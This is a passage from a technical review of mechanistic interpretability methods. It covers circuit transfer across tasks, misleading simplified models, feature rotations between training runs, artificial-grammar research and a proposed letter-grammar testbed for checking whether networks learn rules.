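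That model sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks, and the figure leaves out one network that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons once that network is included. The same study tested 23 open models, 17 of which send every token through all their neurons. These 17 belong to four families, and in each family larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token to stay within the same increase in error, and the largest needed about 286,000. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore be very long, even if each neuron has a clear function.

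*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November 2026, came closer to the question of use by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responded to a prompt about a password-cracking program and to another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect in both cases was to add "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

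These results come from large language models, and a small transformer trained on brackets may use its neurons differently. Researchers can check by scoring every neuron and every autoencoder feature on the same strings, then changing the best neuron and the best feature in the same way. They should choose both on one set of strings and compare them on another, because the best of several hundred candidates will match almost any property partly by luck.

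## Do explanations hold for other inputs, models and languages?

Testing a feature on different strings from those used to choose it guards against a chance result, but both sets of strings usually come from the same source. The feature may still fail on longer strings, in a second network trained the same way, or in a model of English. Psychologists tested how general people's knowledge was by changing the letters. Researchers can similarly test an explanation of a network by changing the inputs, then the network, then the language.

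### One circuit for two tasks

To find a circuit, researchers usually collect prompts for a task, score every connection in the model by how much it affects each answer, average the scores over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. Rai, Geva and Yao point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that this procedure always returns one circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others.

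They judged circuits by their faithfulness. Let m be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. The researchers measured m for the full model, for the circuit alone, and with no part of the model working normally. To disable a part, they gave it the activations from a similar prompt with a different answer. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

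If m is 5 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the tested circuit scores higher than the full model, and falls below 0 if it scores lower than the empty circuit.

One experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and circuits that each contained 5 per cent of the model's connections. Half the prompts were additions, and the other half listed which object was in which box, then asked what one box contained.

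| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits put together. Of its connections, 28 per cent belonged to both, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit and 55 per cent only to the box circuit. High faithfulness like that in the last row is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

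### Variants of the same task

The same thing could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models and tested it on other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

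| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying what a box contains | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals depend heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. Many of its variants differed only in which object the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Of the 35 pairs from other tasks, 15 transferred in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither.

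The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The first mechanism may include the second, the two may only overlap, or a connection that the second variant needs may have ranked just below the cutoff for the first variant's circuit. Counting shared connections doesn't show which explanation is right, because pairs that transferred in one direction shared about as many as pairs that transferred in both.

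Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding one circuit per group. This grouping separated the variants in all seven of the clearest pairs, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping revealed a boundary in only two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Researchers can use it to find where mechanisms might differ, but they still have to test each possible difference.

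### Simplified models that mislead

An explanation can also fail on new inputs because it leaves something out. Researchers often plot activations along the few directions in which they vary most and interpret the plot. They assume that the network would behave much the same with only those directions. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by building and running the simplified networks.

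They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 bracket strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of ten. They scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners, so a network that used only the previous nine symbols would miss the partner. The networks were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting, they got about 75 per cent right.

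Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention. An attention head computes one list of numbers, a query, for the current position and another, a key, for each position it can attend to. It attends most where the query and key match best. The researchers either reduced these lists to a few dimensions or replaced each list with the nearest of a few typical ones. With four dimensions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. The two often disagreed on new patterns, where the original still did well.

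The simplified lists seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but to lose finer distinctions. The coarse information is often enough for familiar strings. A researcher who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network generalised.

Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. These networks usually attended most to the last unclosed bracket, unlike most of those that Wen and colleagues trained. Friedman and colleagues therefore simplified the network by giving all the attention to the best-matching position. This hardly changed the predictions, except on deeper strings, where the simplified network did slightly better than the original. On those strings, the original often attended most to the right bracket but gave too much attention to others. "It looks up the last unclosed bracket" is a good description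 of the network at depths up to ten, but overstates how well it does this at greater depths.

The same study tested slightly larger transformers trained on Java code. Simplifying their attention changed predictions more for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java. The effect was especially large when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified one head, the network agreed with the original on 75 per cent of such predictions in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in another language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because human-written code has other clues to which bracket comes next. With both bracket strings and code, the simplified networks matched the originals less well on some unfamiliar inputs, but a researcher could not have predicted from the bracket strings which inputs those would be in code.

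Lampinen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated one likely cause in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a network to report an easy feature and a hard one, then kept only the directions in which its activations varied most. With two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but could only guess the hard one, which required at least four. A feature can therefore be essential to the network's task even if it accounts for little of the variation in its activations.

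Friedman and colleagues mention a similar problem in neuroscience. Early studies of the retina used bars and grids as stimuli. Later experiments with more natural scenes found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which simple stimuli could not have revealed. Their own study was limited to small models and simplified one component at a time. An explanation of a whole circuit simplifies many components at once and might therefore be less accurate.

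### The same network, trained again

An explanation that holds for every input may still describe only one network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists generalisability as an open problem. It also lists, as a failure of sparse autoencoders, that their features change with the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices).

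Some differences between training runs are superficial. One network might represent an open bracket as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), with every weight that writes or reads these numbers changed to match. The two networks would behave identically, but an autoencoder trained on one would give wrong results on the other. The second network's directions are a rotation of the first's, much as psychologists' transfer strings replace one set of letters with another.

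McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such rotations in two kinds of model. The first was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights, trained on strings with three bracket types. At each position it had to report the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the string had broken a rule, rather than predict the next symbol. Five runs shared input and output weights, which McCann copied from the first run and froze, and five more shared no weights. The second was Pythia-70m, a language model with nine independently trained versions.

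McCann trained an autoencoder on one run and applied it to another, first without a rotation and then with the best rotation found from a batch of activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Runs compared | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket models with shared input and output weights | Below 0 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
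| Independent bracket models | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Independent Pythia-70m models | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The improvement is large, but high reconstruction scores don't show that the features mean the same thing in both runs. On the bracket models, the autoencoder also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and correlations as real activations. A rotation that matched only these properties could therefore have produced most of the improvement.

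A better test is whether a feature is active at the same places in the same strings. After rotation, the average correlation between runs was 0.27 to 0.74 for the bracket models, depending on the layer, and 0.25 to 0.44 for Pythia. Without rotation, the Pythia correlations were close to zero. The rotation recovers a good part of what the features respond to, but far from all.

McCann also matched the heads, neurons and directions of four bracket models to those of the first as closely as possible, then used the first to predict how much each of ten components would matter in the others. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.52 to 0.69, well below 0.99, the standard McCann had set in advance. The weights didn't match either, although three of the four models behaved almost exactly like the first. An account of which components matter in one run is therefore only a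 rough guide to another run, even on a task this small.

McCann found the rotations statistically indistinguishable from random ones, but also reports that autoencoders trained separately on different Pythia runs had very similar features, with average similarities of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. These findings are hard to reconcile, because if one model's features were a random rotation of the other's, the closest match among several thousand would usually have a similarity below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, in which case we could learn little about the models from the similarity.

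McCann acknowledges that both models are small and that nobody has tested the idea on models with more than ten billion weights. McCann also tested steering, which changes a model's output by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, but applied the lists to other runs without rotating them. The experiments therefore show that steering transfers badly without rotation, but they don't test whether rotation would fix it.

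### What counts as the same mechanism?

Results like these are hard to summarise because two networks can share a mechanism in some senses but not others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) separates five kinds of similarity. Two components may have the same function, develop at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the space of weights or activations. Only having the same function is strictly necessary. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 2 in layer 1" may do different jobs in different runs.

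Trott tried the scheme on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds each. In nearly all of them, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

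The development curves correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly, so the similar starting points are better evidence. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models used the result.

One objection to seeking explanations that generalise is that interpretability may only need to describe particular models, especially if automated methods can analyse each new one quickly. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to say how those descriptions are similar. The case for generality is stronger for testbeds, because hardly anyone cares about a particular small transformer trained on brackets, and an explanation of it is useful only if some part of that explanation holds elsewhere.

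### From artificial grammars to human language

Psychologists have long had to ask whether findings about letter strings apply to natural languages. Uddén and Männel (2018), in *Artificial Grammar Learning and Its Neurobiology*, explain that artificial grammars are useful because nobody has learned the language before and because researchers can study its structure without interference from meaning. Researchers can also give similar tasks to infants, adults and animals.

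Many artificial grammars differ from natural languages in having no phrases within phrases, no word categories such as noun and verb, and no meaning. Uddén and Männel argue that researchers must find out which of these differences are superficial and which prevent conclusions about natural language. They add that even within artificial grammars, researchers have rarely tested people on new kinds of strings, such as longer ones.

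Uddén and Männel combined seven brain imaging studies that compared responses to ungrammatical and grammatical strings from artificial grammars. The most consistent response was in the frontal operculum on both sides of the brain. Processing sentence structure in natural language mainly involves the left side, especially the left inferior frontal gyrus and part of the left temporal lobe. The combined studies showed activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus but not in that part of the temporal lobe. However, only one of the seven studies used sound, so some of the difference may reflect reading letters instead of listening to speech.

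The type of grammar may also matter. The temporal area did respond in some studies with nested grammars and in some with BROCANTO, an invented language with nouns, verbs and other word categories. Participants learn it by playing a board game in which the words refer to pieces and moves. Uddén and Männel recommend using such hybrids and repeating results in natural languages. People who do well on some artificial grammar tasks also tend to process certain natural sentences better, which is evidence of a link between the two kinds of learning.

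### From synthetic tasks to language models

The most extensive test of whether synthetic results carry over to large language models concerns network design rather than interpretability. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, compared designs on five synthetic tasks, one of which used context-free grammars like those in the earlier study with Li. The tasks had to meet four criteria:

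- they need several steps of processing, unlike copying
- the network has to solve them without writing out its reasoning
- they do not depend mainly on handling inputs longer than those in training
- they involve skills that matter in real use

Reber and Allen's grammar would fail the first criterion, because the last two symbols always determine what may come next. The third criterion works well for comparing designs, because results on longer inputs vary a lot between runs. It works less well for interpretability, because it often takes longer and deeper strings to distinguish a rule from a shortcut.

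Proponents of synthetic tasks argue that they give clear, repeatable results. When Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, random variation alone could change their scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, which is as large as many supposed improvements. On a synthetic task, one design might score 90 per cent and another 5 per cent. Researchers can also generate unlimited data, control its difficulty and train many networks.

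One result from an invented grammar did lead to a better language model. Allen-Zhu developed the fixed, equal attention from the earlier study into the Canon layer, which adds to the vector at each position a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it. On the synthetic tasks, transformers with this layer could follow chains of facts two to four times as long as those without it.

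Allen-Zhu's Part 4.2 (2026) then tested the predictions in 64 training runs on ordinary text, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In every setting, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them on an average of 13 standard tests. The gains were 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. Another prediction from the synthetic tasks was that a simple alternative to attention would catch up with a more elaborate one once both had Canon layers. It did, to within 0.3 points. The networks trained on the synthetic tasks had fewer than 100 million weights, and each cost between a hundredth and a thousandth as much to train.

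Some findings did not carry over. Part 4.1 concluded that Canon layers never hurt performance, but in one of the larger models they lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 2 to 3 points. The prediction about longer chains of facts remains largely untested, because none of the large models could follow even two steps reliably. For instance, they had to give Bob's birth year after reading that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. With three years to choose from, most did no better than guessing. The transformers with 8 billion weights were right about half the time, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text.

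Allen-Zhu concludes that ordinary training at this scale is too insensitive to reveal such differences, and that the synthetic tasks are the better guide. That may be true, but it makes the synthetic predictions hard to refute, because agreement on ordinary text would count in their favour, while a lack of difference would mean only that training was too short.

An artificial test can also hide a weakness. In one common test of memory, a model must find a sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text. With 500 tokens, all 24 model configurations in Part 4.2 scored above 99 per cent. Allen-Zhu then placed ordinary sentences about people's birth years in unrelated text of the same length. Transformers still scored at least 99.5 per cent, but some of the alternatives to transformers fell to about 72 per cent. The magic number was easy to remember because it stood out from the surrounding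 text. The birth-year sentences were just as artificial, but they resembled what models would meet in real text.

All these comparisons concern scores, so they don't show that an explanation of a bracket model applies to a language model. A design can improve scores on both brackets and English while the networks work differently inside. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, are better candidates for transfer. Trott notes that researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and in similar relative positions. In experiments by Rai and colleagues, the only task for which every circuit transferred in both directions was continuing a repeated sequence, the task most closely associated with these heads. Repetition looks the same in any set of symbols, but a mechanism for tracking nesting depth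 is less certain to carry over, because ordinary text and code contain other clues that a network could use instead.

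## What would a testbed with these controls look like?

A small language of linked letters can combine most of these controls. The design below is only an illustration, and its numbers come from counting strings, not from a trained network.

The testbed uses the eight-letter biconditional grammar that people who only memorised strings failed to learn, but leaves out the dot between the halves. The pairs are again D with F, G with L and K with X. Each of the last four letters must be the partner of the letter four places earlier, as in DGKDFLXF.

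### What fragments reveal

Four free choices among six letters give 6⁴ = 1,296 grammatical strings, out of about 1.7 million possible strings of eight letters.

No run of four letters contains both a letter and the one linked to it, so the letters in a run are independent. In the full set, each of the 1,296 possible runs of four occurs five times, once at each place where such a run can start. Each run of three occurs 36 times and each pair 252 times. An n-gram model that uses the three preceding letters therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of predicting any of the last four letters, while the rule predicts them perfectly.

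But a model that sees one more letter, four in all, can make perfect predictions by storing 1,296 runs of five letters. For example, the letter after DGKD is always F. A model that has learned the rule needs only six facts, one partner for each letter, and ignores the three letters in between. A test can distinguish these two models only if it includes runs of five that never occurred in training.

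Different strings share these runs, so the researcher should hold out whole groups of strings rather than single ones. Writing DGKDFLXF in a circle puts linked letters opposite each other, and reading from any other starting point gives another grammatical string. For example, starting one letter later gives GKDFLXFD, which contains three of the four five-letter runs in DGKDFLXF. The eight strings read from one circle form a group. The 1,296 strings form 162 of these groups, and each run of four or five letters occurs in only one group.

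### A cue that favours the wrong strings

Suppose the researcher changes the last letter of DGKDFLXF from F to L, making the ungrammatical string DGKDFLXL. This string is one letter away from exactly two grammatical strings, the original and DGKGFLXL, which has G as its fourth letter. Two grammatical strings always differ in at least two letters, because changing a letter means changing its partner too. A violation can therefore be one letter away from a training string, while a held-out grammatical string is always at least two letters away.

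If the researcher holds out a random 20 per cent of the strings and makes violations from them, the other grammatical neighbour of each violation will be in the training set about 80 per cent of the time. A learner that prefers the string closest to one it remembers would choose the violation in those cases and guess in the rest, so it would be right only about 10 per cent of the time. Similarity to training strings can therefore hide rule learning in a network that also relies on memory, but it can't make a network look as if it has learned the rule.

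The repair is to hold out both neighbours and test them together:

| Beginning | Ending in F | Ending in L |
|---|---|---|
| DGKDFLX | Grammatical | Violation |
| DGKGFLX | Violation | Grammatical |

The researcher holds out the circles of both grammatical strings but keeps DGKKFLXX in training. All four test strings are then exactly two letters from the nearest training string. The two beginnings differ only in their fourth letter, so a model that uses only the previous three letters gives the same answer to both and is right once. A network that favors the letter F regardless of context is also right once.

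Holding out 40 circles at random leaves 976 training strings and gives roughly 775 groups of four like this one. It also makes three earlier letters slightly informative about the next letter, because on average only about 4.5 of the six possible letters still occur after them in training. That doesn't affect the choice between F and L, since neither occurs after FLX in training.

In *Similarity Effects in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Johnstone and Shanks likewise varied whole-string and fragment similarity separately from grammaticality, though in two experiments. The design here equalises only the distance to the *nearest* training string. Suppose a learner adds up its similarity to all of them, and a training string that differs from the test string in n letters counts for qⁿ, where q is between 0 and 1. Take a training string with D in fourth place and F at the end that differs in k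 of the other three linked pairs. It is 2k letters from one grammatical test string, 2k + 2 from the other and 2k + 1 from each violation. It therefore adds more to the grammatical strings than to the violations, by

q²ᵏ(1 − q)²

The same is true of training strings with G and L in those places, and all other training strings count equally for both. No choice of training strings can remove this advantage. The researcher should run such a learner on the test and report its score alongside the network's.

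### The same letters in a different order

A grammatical string always has as many Ds as Fs, as many Gs as Ls and as many Ks as Xs, and a single wrong letter always makes at least one of these pairs unequal. A network could therefore choose the last letter by identifying which partner is still missing, without having learned where it belongs.

In an earlier version of their comparison of people and networks, *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues avoided this cue by exchanging two different letters within one half of a string. The same method works here. After DGDKF the next letter must be L, and after DKDGF it must be X. Both beginnings contain the same letters and still need another F, an L and an X, so counting letters doesn't help predict the next one.

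The repeated D guards against another shortcut. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied attention to brackets) distinguishes two ways to copy a string. A network can keep track of its position, or it can find an earlier match for the letters it has just produced and use whatever came next. In the linked language, a network that has just read F could look for a D in the first half and give the partner of the letter after it. This method is ambiguous in DGDK because the two Ds are followed by different letters. A network that always used the first D would still succeed, so the researcher should also test the last letter of these strings, where the second D is the right one.

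DGDGFLFL and DKDKFXFX should stay in training so that every completed test string is again two letters away from its nearest training string. These two training strings also contain the runs DGFL and DKFX, which cause a learner that relies on four-letter runs to choose the wrong letter each time.

The training strings can influence which method a network learns. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) trained networks to imitate ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot that repeats parts of what users write, and varied how often the same runs of words recurred. Networks trained with the least repetition did much worse on text with more, and those trained with the most did poorly on text with less. In the linked language, 936 of the 1,296 first halves contain a repeated letter and 360 do not, so training should include both kinds and the researcher should report their scores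 separately.

### A second pairing and an untrained network

For a crossover, the researcher trains a second network, with the same starting weights, on the pairs D with G, F with K and L with X. The two languages have no pairs in common, so they share no strings. After DGKD, the first network should prefer F to G as the next letter, and the second should have the opposite preference. Eight pairings share no pair with the first language's, so the researcher can repeat the crossover with different ones.

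Reversing the order of the partners, as Alamia and colleagues did, separates the languages less cleanly. They count a correct string in either grammar as incorrect in the other, but a string whose first half reads the same backwards is correct in both. For example, DGGD is followed by FLLF in both grammars. In the design here, 36 first halves would have this problem.

The crossover also tests what an interpretability method finds. Suppose a method reports a feature for "the next letter must be F". In the second half of a string, this feature should be active when the letter four places earlier is D in the first network, or K in the second. If the feature tracks D in both networks, it doesn't represent the next letter, though it may represent an earlier one.

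However, the crossover can't rule out memory. Every string in one language differs from every string in the other by at least four letters, so strings from a network's own language also resemble its training strings more closely than strings from the other language do.

The untrained control is the same network before its first training step. It should be right about half the time on the balanced tests, but some measures of its internal workings may still be high. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) tested attention heads by rearranging the input. A positional head keeps attending to the same places, while a symbolic head follows the symbols to their new places. They proved that a head can do both only if it spreads its attention evenly. In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez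 Macias and colleagues (2026) found that the positional and symbolic scores both start high, because attention in an untrained network is nearly even. A high positional score is therefore evidence of learning only if the symbolic score is low.

### Four places back or the same place?

When every first half has four letters, "the letter four places back" and "the letter in the same place in the first half" are always the same letter. To separate the two rules, the researcher has to vary the length of the halves and put a marker, such as #, between them so that a network can tell when the first half has ended.

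The marker also gives the network a reference point for measuring positions. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a two-layer transformer that can copy any string up to a chosen length. The first layer records how far each position is from the latest marker, and the second uses that distance to find the right symbol.

One version of the experiment trains a network only on strings with four-letter halves and the marker, then tests it on DGKXK#, which has a five-letter first half. A network that uses the letter in the same place in the first half should output F, the partner of D. A network that uses the letter four back, not counting the marker, should output L, the partner of G. Testing it on GDKXK# reverses the two predictions, which controls for a bias toward either letter.

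The network may do neither. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports that models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise to longer ones. A second version therefore trains on halves of three, four and six letters and tests on halves of five. No single distance fits that training set, so success would be better evidence for the same-place rule.

The second version probably needs a network with at least two layers. Wen, Zhang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer using any of several common position encodings can't copy all strings of zeros and ones up to length five, because the distance to the right symbol depends on the string's length. Two layers can be enough. If the proof extends to linked letters, a one-layer network can learn the first version but not the second, and a method's report of a complete same-place mechanism in that network would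 be wrong.

Failure on much longer halves would be only weak evidence that a network had not learned the rule. In Urrutia and colleagues' 2026 study, a network that followed chains of matching letters stayed above 90 per cent correct on inputs 53 times as long as those in training, but one that had to count places back barely generalised. Guo and colleagues found that standard transformers failed to copy long runs of one letter, even at lengths within the training range.

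### Replacing an activation

A causal intervention can test whether the network uses its record of the fourth letter. The researcher gives the network DGKDFLX, where the correct next letter is F, and replaces the activation at the fourth position after the first layer with the one the same network produces on XLKG. If the network gets the fourth letter from that activation, it should now output L, the partner of G.

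This replacement makes the possible answers easy to distinguish. An output of F would mean the intervention had no effect. K would suggest that the intervention had transferred a finished answer instead of the fourth letter, because K is the correct next letter after XLKG. The network can't have memorised the expected result, DGKGFLXL, because it isn't in the training set.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) illustrates why the researcher should name the expected answer in advance. In one example, a model had to add 3 to an intermediate value of 2. The inserted activation came from a problem in which that value was 12 and the final answer was 11, so the predicted answer was 12 + 3 = 15. None of 384 interventions produced the predicted answer, although 13 answers changed. Counting only changed answers would have made the result look more favourable.

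Two controls should leave the answer at F. The first uses an activation from XLKD, which has the same fourth letter as the original string. The second replaces the activation at the third position. If the main intervention has no effect, the first layer may already have copied the fourth letter to later positions, so the researcher should also replace the activations there before concluding that the network doesn't use that letter.

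### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what a network would do in each test if it used only one method. In the first test, the network chooses the last letter after DGKDFLX and DGKGFLX. In the second, it chooses between L and X after DGDKF and DKDGF. The third test uses a network trained only on halves of four letters, and the last is the intervention just described.

| What the network does | Last letter correct | Sixth letter correct | Answer after DGKXK# | Answer after the intervention |
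|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the letter in the same place | 100% | 100% | F | L |
| Uses the letter four places back | 100% | 100% | L | L |
| Finds an earlier match, choosing at random if there are several | 100% | 50% | No preference | L |
| Supplies a missing partner | 100% | 50% | No preference | L |
| Knows runs of up to four letters | 50% | 50% or less | No preference | No change |
| Stores runs of five letters | 50% | 50% or less | L, if it has stored GKXK | No preference |
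| Compares with the nearest training string | 50% | 50% | No preference | No preference |
| Adds up similarity to all training strings | Above 50% | Above 50% | No preference | L more likely |
| Has had no training | About 50% | About 50% | No preference | No consistent change |

Real answers will rarely match a row exactly. Zuidema and colleagues recommend writing each hypothesis as a small program and calculating how probable it makes the whole set of answers. If a hypothesis predicts a particular answer to each of n questions, and m of the network's answers match, that probability is

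(1 − ε)ᵐ × εⁿ⁻ᵐ

where ε allows for occasional errors. A hypothesis with no preference between two answers gives (1/2)ⁿ. Van Heijningen and colleagues used this method to analyse their zebra finches' choices.

The researcher can compare only the hypotheses in the table, but a network may combine several of them or use one that nobody has thought of. Even after a clear match with the first row, the researcher would need a network with a known circuit to check a description of particular attention heads.

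The language also has no nesting, and the network has to track only a few properties at a time. A method that finds the fourth letter here might not separate the thousands of overlapping features in a large language model.
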